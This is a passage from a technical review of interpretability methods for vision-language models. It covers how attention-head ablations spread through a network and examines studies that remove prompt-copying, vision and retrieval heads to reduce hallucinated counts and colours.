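These figures describe which channels the weights of text-only models permit, not how much information moves through those channels for a given prompt. McGrath and colleagues found a narrower response on actual prompts. In their example cases, ablating one attention layer substantially increased a later attention layer's contribution to the predicted word but barely changed the contributions of the other attention layers. They describe this evidence as largely anecdotal. It also covers only contributions to one word, and a layer's attention could shift considerably without changing its contribution.

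The architecture makes it unavoidable that a change to one head will have some effect on other layers, so experiments have to establish how large this effect is, whether it moves attention towards the image or the text, and whether the change in the model's behaviour depends on it.

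## How is the spread of an intervention measured?

Researchers can measure the spread of an intervention by looking for changes in the attention of later layers, in the vectors those layers hold, or in the model's answers to questions the intervention did not target. To find out whether a change affects behaviour, they have to undo it and see whether the behaviour reverts.

### Image attention, layer by layer

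The simplest measure is the image attention share of each layer:

share(layer) = average, over heads and receiving positions i, of Σⱼ a(i, j), with j running over the image tokens

The researcher computes the measure with and without the intervention and subtracts one result from the other. The difference shows where in the network a shift begins and how long it lasts. This calculation requires only the recorded attention weights.

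A layer's average may not show whether one head changed or many. In a layer of 32 heads, the average share rises by two points if one head goes from 10% to 74%, or if every head rises by two points. The average should also leave out the ablated head, because the model no longer uses its output. Reporting only the layer with the largest change overstates the typical change.

Serra and colleagues used a different normalisation in their study of Chameleon and Emu3. For each image token, they added up the attention from all text positions and heads, then divided by the total for all image tokens, including the end-of-image marker. The results sum to one, so they describe how attention is distributed within the image. Unlike the image attention share, this measure changes if attention moves from one patch to another and stays the same if attention to every image token doubles.

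Neither measure detects every change in a head's match scores. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) points out that, in steering, attention changes only if the scores of different sources shift by different amounts. For example, adding 2 to every score leaves the softmax weights unchanged. The paper also compares attention on task-relevant tokens before and after steering, and links disrupted attention there to worse performance.

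A larger problem is that a token can draw much attention but carry little content, as already seen with Chameleon's last image token. Serra and colleagues found the same pattern at Chameleon's 32nd image token and at a few Emu3 tokens that encode the image's size. These size tokens drew 10% to 40% of the text's attention to the image before layer 17 and after layer 30.

One remedy is to measure what the head copies from the image to position i, which is the vector Σⱼ a(i, j) xⱼVO, summed over image tokens. Its length depends on both the attention weights and the vectors they multiply, so a patch with a tenth of the attention and a vector of length 2 can add 0.2, while a token with half of the attention and a vector of length 0.1 adds at most 0.05.

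Leaving the heavily attended tokens out of the calculation is riskier. In *Not All Tokens and Heads Are Equally Important*, Tang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) call them sink tokens and describe them as absorbing attention without contributing meaning. Yet they multiplied attention to these tokens by 20 for yes/no questions about objects, and concluded from the results that the tokens matter. For captions, they multiplied it by 0.4. It therefore makes sense to report the share with and without sink tokens.

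### Attention multiplied by its gradient

Tang and colleagues also used a measure that gives more weight to attention that affects the answer:

I(i, j) = | Σₕ aₕ(i, j) × ∂L/∂aₕ(i, j) |

Here h runs over the heads of a layer, and L is the loss, which is low when the model gives the required answer a high probability. The gradient ∂L/∂a is the rate at which the loss changes as an attention weight changes. Multiplying it by the weight estimates how much the loss would change if that weight fell to zero and the others stayed the same. A sink token whose vector has no effect on the answer would score close to zero, even if it receives a lot of attention.

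The flow from image to text is the average of I(i, j) over all pairs of a text position and an image token. On 500 photographs, both this measure and ordinary attention were low for image tokens and high for the system prompt. Comparing the flow before and after an ablation would measure the spread of the ablation's effects.

The estimate is reliable only for small changes, and it ignores the increase in the other attention weights when a connection is blocked. Two heads with contributions of +0.3 and −0.3 cancel out because the formula sums over heads before taking the absolute value. Averaging over pairs also favours small groups of tokens. If 500 image tokens have a total flow of 10 into one position and 20 text tokens have a total of 2, the average is 0.02 for the image tokens and 0.1 for the text tokens, although most of the flow comes from the image.

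An ablation can also change the measured flows without changing the routes the model uses, because the flows depend on the gradient of the loss. The usual loss is −log p, where p is the probability of the required answer, and its gradient with respect to that answer's score has size 1 − p. If an ablation raises p from 0.5 to 0.95, this factor falls from 0.5 to 0.05, and every flow in the network shrinks roughly tenfold. Using the ratio of image flow to text flow within a run avoids most of this problem, as does replacing the loss with the gap between the scores of two answers.

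### Changes in the vectors

To detect changes that attention weights miss, researchers compare the vector x at some position and layer with its counterpart x′ after the intervention:

cosine similarity = (x · x′) / (‖x‖ ‖x′‖)

relative change = ‖x′ − x‖ / ‖x‖

Cosine similarity compares only directions, while the second measure also registers a change in length. Neither shows which information changed, and a cosine is hard to interpret without a baseline. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) examined the summed output of a group of heads that read the image in unaltered Qwen3-VL models. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the cosine was 0.95 for the same image with questions in two languages and 0.50 for two images with questions in the same language. In the 2-billion-parameter model, the figures were 0.87 and 0.78, so the output for the same image was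 only slightly more similar than the output for two different images.

Serra and colleagues measured content with neighbourhood overlap:

overlap = (1 / nk) Σᵢ |N(i) ∩ R(i)|

For each of n images, N(i) is the set of k images whose vectors are most similar to its own, and R(i) is the set that a reference counts as similar, such as other pictures of the same animal. With k = 30, the overlap between N(i) and R(i) exceeded 0.4 at Chameleon's end-of-image token and stayed near zero at its 32nd and last image tokens, which suggests that those two carried little content. To measure spread, one could use the neighbours from the untouched run as the reference, but this would miss some changes. If an intervention rotated all the vectors in the same way, the overlap would stay at 1, even though later heads, whose matrices are fixed, would process the rotated vectors differently.

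A probe is a small model trained to read a particular fact from a vector. Gandikota and colleagues showed Qwen3-VL-8B a row of six panels, each containing a letter inside a shape, and gave it tasks such as listing the letters inside every star. They trained probes on the vector at the last comma to predict which panel the model would read next. The probes were right 98% of the time at layer 18 and 100% at layer 20.

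However, the model's choice could still be changed at layer 20. When the researchers hid the next panel from the text tokens from that layer onwards, the model skipped to the following matching panel in 72.2% of lists, compared with only 2.8% when they hid it from layer 25 onwards. A probe can therefore find information in a vector before that information determines the model's output. After an ablation, a probe can also fail because the vectors have shifted, even if the information is still there, so researchers should also train a new probe on the altered run.

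### Scores on other tasks

Benchmark scores measure how an intervention affects other behaviour, without any assumption about attention or vectors. They can detect harm only to the abilities tested, so the choice of benchmarks matters. If the intervention targets heads that copy from the prompt, a fair set of benchmarks includes tasks where copying gives the right answer.

A stable score can also conceal many changed answers. Suppose an ablation breaks b answers out of n and corrects c others:

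change in accuracy = (c − b) / n

standard error ≈ √(b + c) / n

If an intervention on 1,000 questions breaks 40 answers and corrects 36, accuracy falls by only 0.4 points, which is within the standard error of about 0.9. But 7.6% of the answers changed between right and wrong. Counting both kinds of change shows much more about the spread than the difference in accuracy does. A random-head control is also useful, since removing any heads will change some answers.

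### Mediation tests

Researchers use a mediation test to find out whether an intervention's effect passes through a particular later component. They record that component's output in the untouched run, apply the intervention, and write the recorded output back in so that the intervention cannot change it. Everything else recomputes as usual. To measure a direct effect, they instead hold every later component fixed.

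share of the effect that needs the component = 1 − (effect with it held / effect with nothing held)

Gandikota and colleagues used the method to study what determines the language of Qwen3-VL-8B's answers. They gave the model an image of four coloured shapes and asked, in English, German, French or Chinese, which shape had a certain colour. They then copied the outputs of 16 attention heads, in layers 19 to 35, into this run from another run with a different language and image. If the original question was in German about a circle and the other was in French about a square, the patch succeeded when the model answered "cercle" in the original run. Neither run would normally produce that word, so the patch could not have succeeded by copying a finished answer.

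The patch changed the language in 95.3% of cases, while patching the same number of random heads never changed it. The researchers then repeated the patch while holding various later components at their original values. They also ran a harder version with small drawings of objects.

| Held at its original value | Language changed: coloured shapes | Language changed: objects |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95.3% | 87.6% |
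| MLPs in layers 33–35 | 0.9% | 5.0% |
| MLPs in layers 28–32 | 10.7% | 4.4% |
| Other attention heads in layers 33–35 | 91.3% | 79.7% |

By the formula, 99% of the effect on coloured shapes and 94% of the effect on objects depended on the last three MLPs. The researchers found a similar result when they scattered the shapes on a blank canvas and searched for the language heads again. Patching the 16 heads from this search changed the language in 100.0% of cases, but this rate fell to 8.3% when they held the late MLPs fixed.

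These shares need not add up to 100%. For coloured shapes, the MLPs in layers 28 to 32 account for 89% by the same formula, so the two groups of MLPs together account for far more than 100%. One would expect this if the language signal passes through both groups in turn, since blocking it at either group would be enough to stop it.

Holding a component fixed isn't neutral either. In the German example, the held MLPs keep adding what they added when the answer was "Kreis", which may counteract the patched heads. The test therefore shows that the late MLPs have to change for the language to change, but not that their change would be enough.

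Gandikota and colleagues tested both necessity and sufficiency in a different part of the model. They showed the model four panels and asked for the letter inside a named shape. At the word for the shape, certain heads determine which panel to read, and later heads carry that choice to the position where the model answers. Copying the first group's outputs from another run made the model read the panel chosen in that run in 85.9% of cases. When the researchers blocked this change from reaching the later heads, the original answer returned in 99.8% of cases. When they gave the changed information only to the later heads and left the rest of the run untouched, the answer changed in 89.0% of cases. The later heads were therefore necessary for the effect and sufficient to produce most of it.

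Holding a component fixed also requires a control. The heads that finally read the letter form their queries from the carried choice. Holding those queries fixed restored the original answer in 98.4% of cases, but when the same number of random heads were held fixed, the answer still changed to the new choice in 86.5%.

Freezing later attention at its original weights, as Elhage and colleagues described, also tests whether changes in that attention mediate an ablation's effect. If the ablation still changed the behaviour with attention frozen, any rise in image attention would be a by-product. This is plausible because Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, found that freezing all attention scores in text-only models reduced the performance of refusal steering by only 8.83%.

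### A proposed test of reliance on the image

Another design, which has been proposed but has no results yet, would test directly whether an ablation makes the model rely more on the image. It would compare four runs: the untouched model and the ablated model, each with and without a block on attention from text to image.

extra reliance = (loss from the block with the heads ablated) − (loss from the block with the heads intact)

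Suppose blocking the connections reduces the untouched model's accuracy from 60% to 50%, and the ablated model's from 75% to 55%. The drop is 10 points for the untouched model and 20 for the ablated model, so the ablated model depends more on those connections.

The block must be partial. If it removed all image information, both models might fall to the same guessing rate of 25%. The losses would then be 35 and 50 points, and the 15-point difference would reflect only the accuracy gained from the ablation. Blocking only the layers where image attention rose would be more informative. Ablating random heads in two further runs would show whether the extra reliance is specific to the chosen heads.

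The choice of positions matters just as much. When Gandikota and colleagues blocked the letter-reading heads from attending to the image at the answer position, Qwen3-VL-8B still gave the right answer in 88.2% of cases, because information about the letter had also reached the tokens before that position. When they blocked this second route as well, the model was right in only 2.6% of cases. Blocking only one route could make both models appear to rely little on the image.

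Gandikota and colleagues have already combined a head intervention with a limit on image access. In the letter-listing task, they replaced the outputs of 32 heads at the word for the shape with outputs from a run where that shape appeared in different panels. This changed the next answer in only 21.0% of cases. The same replacement changed the answer in 64.5% of cases when they let the comma token attend to the image only through the letter-reading heads. Without this limit, the comma token attends to the image again and usually overrides the replacement. The effect of changing a few heads can thus depend heavily on what other heads can still attend to.

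### Replacement values the model never produces

Some of the spread after a zero ablation may be a reaction to the unnatural zero, and a different replacement value can change the result. When Gandikota and colleagues zeroed all 16 language heads, the model switched to English in 99.6% of German runs, 88.4% of French runs and no Chinese runs. When they instead set the same heads to their average output for English questions, every run switched, including the Chinese ones. Zeroing alone would have suggested that these heads have no influence on Chinese answers.

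An average isn't neutral either, and here it carried a definite instruction to use English. Averages also tend to be shorter than the vectors being averaged. For example, the average of (3, 0) and (0, 3) is (1.5, 1.5), whose length is about 2.1 instead of 3. Averaging can therefore shrink a head's output and so alter the normalisation in later layers, although *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* describes its mean ablation as preserving the head's overall magnitude.

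Resample ablation avoids both problems because the replacement is a real output of the head. The combination of activations may still be unusual, because the head's output comes from a French run while the rest of the run is German. Using inputs that differ in only one respect reduces this mismatch, and testing several replacement inputs shows whether the result depends on which one is used.

A patch that should not change the answer can measure how much disturbance patching itself still causes. When Gandikota and colleagues replaced the language heads' outputs with those from a run with a different image but the same language, the answer stayed the same in 100.0% of cases for coloured shapes and 91.1% for objects. Patching by itself therefore changed about 9% of answers in the object task.

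### When the answer's words change

Image attention rose after the prompt-copying heads were removed, but the replies also changed. Since that study measured attention from the assistant's tokens, the new wording may have contributed to the rise.

Feeding the same answer to both versions of the model removes this influence. Gandikota and colleagues did this in their language experiments by feeding the words generated by the patched run into the run that supplied the head outputs.

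Write s(heads, text) for the image attention share with given heads and a given answer text. The total change then splits into two parts:

s(ablated, new) − s(intact, old) = [s(ablated, old) − s(intact, old)] + [s(ablated, new) − s(ablated, old)]

The first bracket is the effect of the ablation with the text held fixed, and the second is the effect of the new words. Suppose the share rises from 50% to 60% overall, but only to 53% when the ablated model reads the old answer. The ablation then accounts for three percentage points and the new wording for seven.

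The split can depend on which text the researcher fixes. An ablated model that would have written "three waterlilies" may attend unusually when it has to continue from "four waterlilies". The researcher can test how much this matters by repeating the comparison with the ablated model's answer as the fixed text. If the ablation raises image attention by a similar amount on both texts, the wording is unlikely to explain the rise.

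## What happened when prompt-copying heads were removed?

A vision-language model that correctly counts three waterlilies in a picture may still describe four when the prompt says "Describe the four waterlilies". *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, first released in January 2026, identified attention heads that contribute to this error and removed them. The models then gave the correct count far more often. Attention also moved from the text towards the image, even in layers where the researchers had removed no heads.

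### How the models responded to false counts

The study covers three models with about 7 billion parameters each. LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL use the same language model, Qwen2, with different image encoders, while Janus-Pro uses DeepSeek-LLM. The pictures come from CountBench, a set of 491 images with labelled object counts.

The researchers first asked the model how many objects were in each image and kept the images it counted correctly. They then asked it to describe one to five more objects than the image contained. A wrong number in its description was therefore unlikely to come from poor counting alone. They limited replies to 75 tokens and used a set of rules to extract the first number that the reply didn't negate.

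With two to four objects in the image, the models usually gave the true count. They still followed the prompt in about 20–40% of cases, mostly when its number was only one too high. Above four objects, they followed it in as many as 80–90% of cases, and the size of the error hardly mattered. The models often failed to correct the prompt even when its number was 50 too high. Qwen2-VL described an image of two wine glasses as showing 52, in 13 rows and 4 columns.

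On the plain counting question, the models were also less certain when an image contained five or more objects, assigning less probability to the correct number and more to neighbouring ones. The correlation between these probabilities and prompt-following was 0.46 in Janus-Pro and 0.37 in Qwen2-VL, but only 0.10 in LLaVA-OneVision. Part of the error may therefore arise because a definite number in the prompt competes with an uncertain one from the image.

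### How the researchers chose the heads

The researchers tested heads one at a time by mean ablation, replacing each head's output with its average over the input's tokens. They defined a head's success rate as the share of answers that switched from the prompt's count to the true count. Head 3 in layer 0 had the highest success rate in both LLaVA-OneVision (48.99%) and Qwen2-VL (38.90%). In Janus-Pro, head 20 in layer 0 had the highest rate (31.18%).

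Many of the other high-ranking heads were also in early layers. Layer 0 contains seven of the top ten in LLaVA-OneVision and five in Qwen2-VL, while layers 0 and 1 contain three of the top ten in Janus-Pro. LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL share five of their top ten heads. The researchers take this as evidence that the copying comes mainly from their shared language model rather than the parts that handle images.

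The name "prompt-copying" describes the effect of removing these heads, since their attention patterns don't explain what they do. LLaVA-OneVision's top head attends mostly to nearby text, and Qwen2-VL's attends to both text and image. Janus-Pro's attends almost entirely to image tokens, which is surprising for a head that helps make the model repeat a false number from the text. None of the three heads clearly focused on the number the model generated.

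The researchers then removed the highest-ranking heads in groups and measured the success rate again.

| Heads removed | LLaVA-OneVision | Janus-Pro | Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.99% | 31.18% | 38.90% |
| 3 | 72.35% | 65.06% | 67.14% |
| 5 | 73.68% | 73.19% | 66.86% |
| 10 | 83.08% | 77.91% | 3.43% |

They settled on ten heads for LLaVA-OneVision and Janus-Pro and three for Qwen2-VL.

Qwen2-VL's result with ten heads shows that the effects of removing single heads can't be assumed to add up. Each of the last five heads had corrected between 5% and 7% of answers when removed alone, but removing them along with the first five eliminated nearly all the benefit. The researchers suggest that removing all ten began to interfere with the model's general ability to generate text. The success rate alone can't confirm this, because it would also be low if the model had gone back to repeating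 the prompt's number.

The effects of removing single heads also overlap. LLaVA-OneVision's ten single-head success rates add up to 264%, so removing different heads individually must correct some of the same answers. A high success rate therefore doesn't mean that a head's contribution is unique.

The study doesn't describe using separate images to choose the heads and to test them, so the success rates may be somewhat too high. Any such bias is unlikely to account for most of the effect, because the effect is large and the same heads also mattered in a task on colours.

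### What changed in the answers

The next table shows the results before and after removal. The "neither" row is 100% minus the sum of the two rows above it.

| | LLaVA-OneVision | Qwen2-VL | Janus-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| False prompt: followed the prompt's count | 42.58% → 1.42% | 56.51% → 3.22% | 64.10% → 10.19% |
| False prompt: gave the true count | 45.68% → 77.80% | 37.70% → 70.66% | 30.54% → 70.90% |
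| False prompt: neither | 11.74% → 20.78% | 5.79% → 26.12% | 5.36% → 18.91% |
| Plain question: correct | 76.89% → 81.24% | 78.49% → 79.29% | 80.32% → 79.41% |

Removing the prompt-copying heads almost eliminated prompt-following in two models and greatly reduced it in the third. It was less effective at producing correct counts. In Qwen2-VL, prompt-following fell by 53 points, but true counts rose by only 33. The "neither" replies include descriptions without a number, which might be accurate, so these replies aren't necessarily errors.

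Some of the corrected descriptions changed in detail as well as in number. LLaVA-OneVision had described 17 water bottles of varying shapes and sizes. Without the ten heads, it described seven and listed their cap colours. The object type was correct in both descriptions.

LLaVA-OneVision also improved by 4.35 points, or about 20 images, on the plain counting question, where the prompt contained no false number. This gain is the main behavioural sign that removing the heads might have improved the model's use of the image as well as weakening the prompt's influence. The other two models each changed by less than one point, or only about four images.

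Removing these heads changed how the models wrote numbers as well as which numbers they chose. The prompts contained counts written as digits, and Janus-Pro used digits in 43.95% of its replies before the removal. Afterwards it used them in 2.81% and spelled the number out in the rest. The share of replies with digits also fell from 28.49% to 4.53% in Qwen2-VL and from 7.87% to 0.50% in LLaVA-OneVision.

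A further test used prompts that stated the correct count, so copying would have given the right answer. The probability of the correct number as a word fell by 18% in LLaVA-OneVision, which rarely used digits anyway. In Qwen2-VL it fell by 32.6%, while the probability of the digit rose by 13.6%. In Janus-Pro, probability shifted the other way, from the digit to the word. Removing the heads therefore seems to have made LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL somewhat less likely to repeat a correct count from the prompt. This measure covers only a single token, and a model could still give the number later in its reply. But testing with the plain question can't detect such a decline, because that question contains no number to copy.

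### Colours and general benchmarks

The researchers removed the same heads in a colour task to test whether the heads were specific to counting. They asked the models to describe, for example, "the purple banana" when the banana was yellow.

| | LLaVA-OneVision | Qwen2-VL | Janus-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false colour | 99.04% → 4.79% | 79.73% → 20.28% | 85.22% → 44.58% |
| Gave the true colour | 0.96% → 79.24% | 20.27% → 70.10% | 14.78% → 45.08% |
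| Named no colour | 0.00% → 15.97% | 0.00% → 9.62% | 0.00% → 10.34% |

The researchers count replies that don't mention a colour as successes, since they don't repeat the error. Excluding those replies makes the improvement smaller, especially for Janus-Pro, but it is still large in all three models. Nobody had chosen the heads for their effect on colour, so this result is stronger evidence than the counting results that the heads play a general role in copying.

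The banana color result is weaker evidence that the models began to rely on the image. Bananas are usually yellow, so a model that ignored the prompt could have answered from general knowledge without using the image. Counting waterlilies is a better test because a model can't get the number in a particular photograph from general knowledge.

The effect on phrasing also differed between models. The share of replies that kept the prompt's sentence structure, whatever colour they named, fell from 94% to 37% in LLaVA-OneVision and from 92% to 65% in Janus-Pro, but rose from 40% to 54% in Qwen2-VL. The researchers can't yet explain this difference.

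Removing the prompt-copying heads changed scores by no more than four points on three general benchmarks: MM-Vet (open-ended questions that combine several abilities), POPE (whether particular objects are present), and CalTech101 (recognizing object categories). Broad damage to vision is therefore unlikely. But none of these benchmarks is designed to test copying from the prompt, so a loss of that ability could easily go unnoticed. For instance, an assistant without these heads might make more mistakes when repeating an order number from a user's message.

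### Where attention moved

For each layer, the researchers measured the share of attention that went from the assistant's tokens to the image. This share rose in all three models, and the share going to text fell by the same amount. The largest rise in any layer was 12.1 percentage points in LLaVA-OneVision, 5.3 in Qwen2-VL and 3.7 in Janus-Pro.

In LLaVA-OneVision, the shift peaked in layer 2. The figure caption gives the peak as layer 27 for Qwen2-VL and layer 22 for Janus-Pro, but the body text reverses them. Qwen2-VL's language model has 28 layers, numbered from 0, so if the caption is right, its largest shift came in the final layer and could not affect any later heads.

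On either version, none of these layers contains a removed head, so the changes count as spread. In LLaVA-OneVision, any direct effect on layer 2 must have come from the seven heads removed from layer 0, a quarter of that layer's heads. The other three removed heads are in layers 11, 14 and 17, too late to affect layer 2 within the same pass.

Attention moved less in a typical layer than it did at the peaks. Appendix H describes a broader shift of attention from text to image across the rest of the network. This shift was early and pronounced in LLaVA-OneVision, and smaller, more spread out and mostly late in the other two models. The researchers say these trends suggest that removing the heads alters the "global flow of multimodal information".

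That conclusion goes beyond the evidence. The study shows that heads across many layers changed where they attend, but it doesn't measure how much image content those heads then copied or whether that content affected the answer.

### Did the attention shift correct the answers?

Removing prompt-copying heads could improve the models' answers without making the models use the image more. Suppose the prompt adds 2 to the score for "four" and the image adds 1 to the score for "three", the correct count. Removing the prompt's contribution leaves "three" ahead, even if the image's contribution stays the same. The answer would change most easily where the image only weakly supports the true count, which is also where the models most often followed the prompt.

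Whether a larger attention shift goes with a larger correction depends on how one measures the correction. One might expect the two to go together if the shift caused the correction.

| | LLaVA-OneVision | Qwen2-VL | Janus-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest rise in image attention share | 12.1 points | 5.3 points | 3.7 points |
| Fall in prompt-following | 41.2 points | 53.3 points | 53.9 points |
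| Fall relative to the starting rate | 97% | 94% | 84% |
| Rise in true counts | 32.1 points | 33.0 points | 40.4 points |
| Change on the plain question | +4.3 points | +0.8 points | −0.9 points |

LLaVA-OneVision had the largest attention shift, and its prompt-following fell the least in percentage points but the most relative to its starting rate. It started at 42.58%, so it could not have fallen by as many points as the other models did. Relative falls, however, make a small absolute change look large when the starting rate is low.

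Three models are too few to establish whether the shift in attention is related to the change in answers. There are only six ways to rank three models, so two unrelated measures would rank them in the same order one time in six. The models also differ in ways that could affect both attention and answers. The researchers removed ten heads from LLaVA-OneVision and three from Qwen2-VL, so the larger attention shift in LLaVA-OneVision may partly reflect the larger removal.

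Janus-Pro is the hardest model to reconcile with the view that attention caused the correction, because it had the smallest attention shift and the largest rise in true counts. The researchers conclude that the removal mainly stopped Janus-Pro from copying the prompt's format and did not make it rely more on the image. LLaVA-OneVision fits the view much better, because its plain counting also improved.

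The cause of the shift is also uncertain because the study doesn't report how attention changes when random heads are removed. Its random-head controls cover only the models' answers. A suitable control for LLaVA-OneVision would remove seven random heads from layer 0 and three from the same later layers as the prompt-copying heads, because ten heads drawn from the whole network would disturb the early layers much less.

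The study also does not report holding the answer text fixed, so the new wording may account for part of the shift. For example, a reply that lists the colours of seven bottle caps may draw more attention to the image than one that says the bottles vary, regardless of which heads are active.

The average used to replace each removed head's output could also contribute to the shift. An image often takes up several hundred tokens, so an average over the whole input comes mostly from image positions (91% with 500 image tokens and 50 others). At a text position, the replacement is therefore mostly what the head would normally produce at image positions, which could change how later heads match text with image. The average also includes later tokens, so image positions receive some information from the question that the causal mask would normally block. Replacing the outputs with zeros, or with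 outputs from a run on a truthful prompt, would show how much of the shift depends on the replacement value.

Even a real increase in attention to the image may not help. Salazar and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-4B's final position doesn't need to attend to the image, and they point out that increasing that attention affects only the direct route. It wouldn't affect image information that reaches the answer through the question tokens. *Role-Break in Attention Heads* (2026) found that the link between image attention and false statements changed direction between two test sets, and that the most informative layers varied between models. The pattern across individual heads predicted false statements more reliably than averages over layers, which the counting study reports.

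### What later studies have traced

The researchers acknowledge that removing the heads may cause secondary changes in other heads and layers, and that they did not trace how those changes arise. Several later studies examine similar conflicts but do not trace these changes either.

*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues, 2026) shares three authors with the counting study. The researchers showed models pictures of objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue strawberry, and asked what colour the object usually is. A small set of heads, mostly in the second half of the network, supported answers from general knowledge. Zeroing those heads at the last token switched 68–96% of these answers to the colour in the picture.

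They then compared the intact models' attention on questions about the picture and questions about the usual colour. In Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-NeXT, the important heads gave the image 19 to 24 points more attention on the picture questions. In PaliGemma, the heads' image share barely changed, although removing them was just as effective. PaliGemma's heads appear to depend on changes in the vectors they read, which attention shares don't measure. These figures describe the chosen heads before any removal, so they don't show how the rest of the network responds afterwards.

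Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination*, studied a conflict closer to the false counts. They asked five models questions that wrongly assumed an object was in the image. To find the heads that favoured the false answer, they replaced each head's output with its output from a run on a question without the false assumption. Zeroing the selected heads reduced false answers from 69.03% to 42.87% in InternVL3-8B and from 28.83% to 22.50% in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Removing the same number of heads chosen at random, in five separate selections, left the rates near normal in every model.

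That control supports the general claim that particular heads matter in this kind of error. But these heads are concentrated in the middle and deep layers, while many of the counting study's heads are in layer 0. The two sets might work in sequence, with early heads passing on the false premise and later heads using it to choose an answer. They might also differ because the researchers used different tasks and selection methods. Removing the early heads while holding the later ones at their original outputs would help distinguish these possibilities, but neither group tried it.

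*Counting Circuits* (2026) describes heads that carry count-related information from image tokens to text tokens, and others that pay little attention to the image but whose output closely matches the model's final count. If removing the prompt-copying heads allowed the second kind to produce the right number, the decisive change could occur in heads whose attention to the image stays nearly the same.

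*How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) offers a method, used on text-only models, for testing the attention shift itself. The researchers copied the output of an early attention layer from a run on a persuasive prompt into a run on an anonymised one, which changed the attention of certain later heads. They then imposed the new attention patterns on those heads without the early change, and separately kept the early change while holding the attention patterns at their original values. The patterns accounted for a substantial part of the effect on the answer.

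The same two tests could be run on the prompt-copying heads. The first would keep those heads but give later heads the attention patterns recorded after the prompt-copying heads were removed. If the model still output "four", the new patterns would not be enough to correct the count. The second would remove the prompt-copying heads but freeze the later attention patterns, to test whether the change in those patterns was necessary. If the model then output "three", the correction must have come through changes in the vectors that later heads copy and MLPs transform.

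## Do other head removals also spread beyond their target?

Removing the prompt-copying heads shifted attention towards the image even in layers that kept all their heads. Researchers in seven other studies chose heads by different criteria, such as strong attention to the image or a role in finding a fact in a long video. Most of them also tested the models on tasks other than the one used to identify the heads, but few examined how the remaining heads responded. These studies therefore offer more evidence about effects on other tasks than about changes in later layers.

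### Vision heads and the use of the image

*Process then Retrieve* comes closest to measuring a change in how a model uses the image. The researchers ranked the heads of PaliGemma-3B by how strongly they attended to the image from the final token. They then suppressed the top-ranked heads and used a second model, Gemma-3-12B, to judge the output. Captions got worse as they suppressed more heads, but answers to questions did not.

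| Heads suppressed | Captions judged accurate | Answers judged accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83% | 68% |
| 5 | 81% | 72% |
| 10 | 78% | 72% |
| 20 | 66% | 68% |

The study used 100 to 200 images. With 100, the standard error of the difference between two such percentages is about six points, so the 17-point fall in caption accuracy is unlikely to be due to chance. The four-point rise in question answering could easily be. The kind of error did change, though. After the suppression, the model more often gave plausible-sounding answers that didn't match the picture, such as naming a common type of object instead of the one shown.

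The paper's largest scored removal took out 20 heads, or 14% of the 144 in PaliGemma-3B's language model (18 layers of eight heads). Removing any 20 heads might have harmed the captions, and the paper describes no random-head control to test this.

The evidence that attention became more diffuse consists of heatmaps, which may not reflect a change in the remaining heads. Suppose two heads each give an important patch 30% of their attention and six others each give it 2%, for an average of 9%. If the researcher suppresses the first two and averages over the rest, the average drops to 2%, even though the remaining heads have not changed. Comparing the same unsuppressed heads before and after the suppression would avoid this problem.

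### Heads for naming and locating objects

*Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models* (Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig, 2026) tested whether naming an object and locating it depend on the same heads in two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 and one InternVL-3.5 model. To locate a named object, the model had to give the coordinates of a box around it.

To find the heads for each task, they took 50 photographs and used an image-editing model to erase one object from a copy of each. They then copied one head's output from the run with the object into the run without it, and calculated:

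mediation fraction = (P_without − P_patched) / (P_without − P_with)

P is perplexity, which is high when the model assigns the correct answer a low probability. A fraction of 1 means the one head restores all the performance the model lost when the object was removed, and 0 means it restores none.

Schaumlöffel and colleagues next zeroed more and more heads in order of their mediation fraction. Removing the heads that mattered most for naming objects strongly damaged localisation, whereas removing heads with fractions near zero had little effect. They conclude that the models first identify an object and then use that information to locate it.

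The paper describes the main heads for naming and localisation as largely distinct. This is true of the top ten for each task, which share only one or two heads, but the top 50 share 20 in LLaVA-7B, 15 in LLaVA-13B and 18 in InternVL. LLaVA-7B has 1,024 heads, so two random sets of 50 would share only two or three. Zeroing its top 50 naming heads therefore removes 40% of its top 50 localisation heads, which could damage localisation even if the model didn't need to name the object first. Zeroing only the naming heads outside the localisation set would distinguish between the two explanations.

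The control was also weak. The researchers chose comparison heads that had made almost no difference when patched, so removing them was likely to do little. In LLaVA, most heads with an appreciable mediation fraction were in layers 11 to 16. Removing random heads from the same layers would have shown how much of the damage comes from disturbing that part of the network.

The ablation curves report only localisation accuracy, so they don't show whether removing localisation heads harms naming. If naming comes first, removing these heads should do it little harm. Another experiment from the same study fits this prediction, although it didn't involve heads. When the researchers shuffled all the image tokens, the models could still name objects but mostly couldn't locate them. LLaVA-7B's localisation score fell from 35.3% to 1.9%, while its naming score rose from 58.1% to 62.4%. InternVL's localisation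 score fell from 72.6% to 4.7%, while its naming score fell only from 83.3% to 81.2%.

### Retrieval heads

The best-controlled evidence that removing heads affects other tasks comes from retrieval heads, which attend from a question to the part of the input that contains the answer. In *A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for these heads in models that process sound as well as text and images. They hid a six-digit number in a long video, either as speech or as a banner shown for one second, and asked, "What is the secret number?" They scored each head by its attention from the question to the number, minus its attention from an uninformative question to the same place.

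Zeroing the retrieval set, the top 5% of heads, reduced Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's accuracy on spoken numbers from 98.3% to 0%. Zeroing the same number of random heads in each layer reduced accuracy only to 96.9%, averaged over three random draws.

They then tried a much smaller set, consisting of heads that ranked in the top 20 for both spoken and displayed numbers. This gave 14 heads in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and 10 in SALMONN Pro 4B, less than 2% of the heads in either model. They tested the models on eight other benchmarks and subtracted the average damage from random removal:

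additional drop = score after random removal − score after removing the chosen heads

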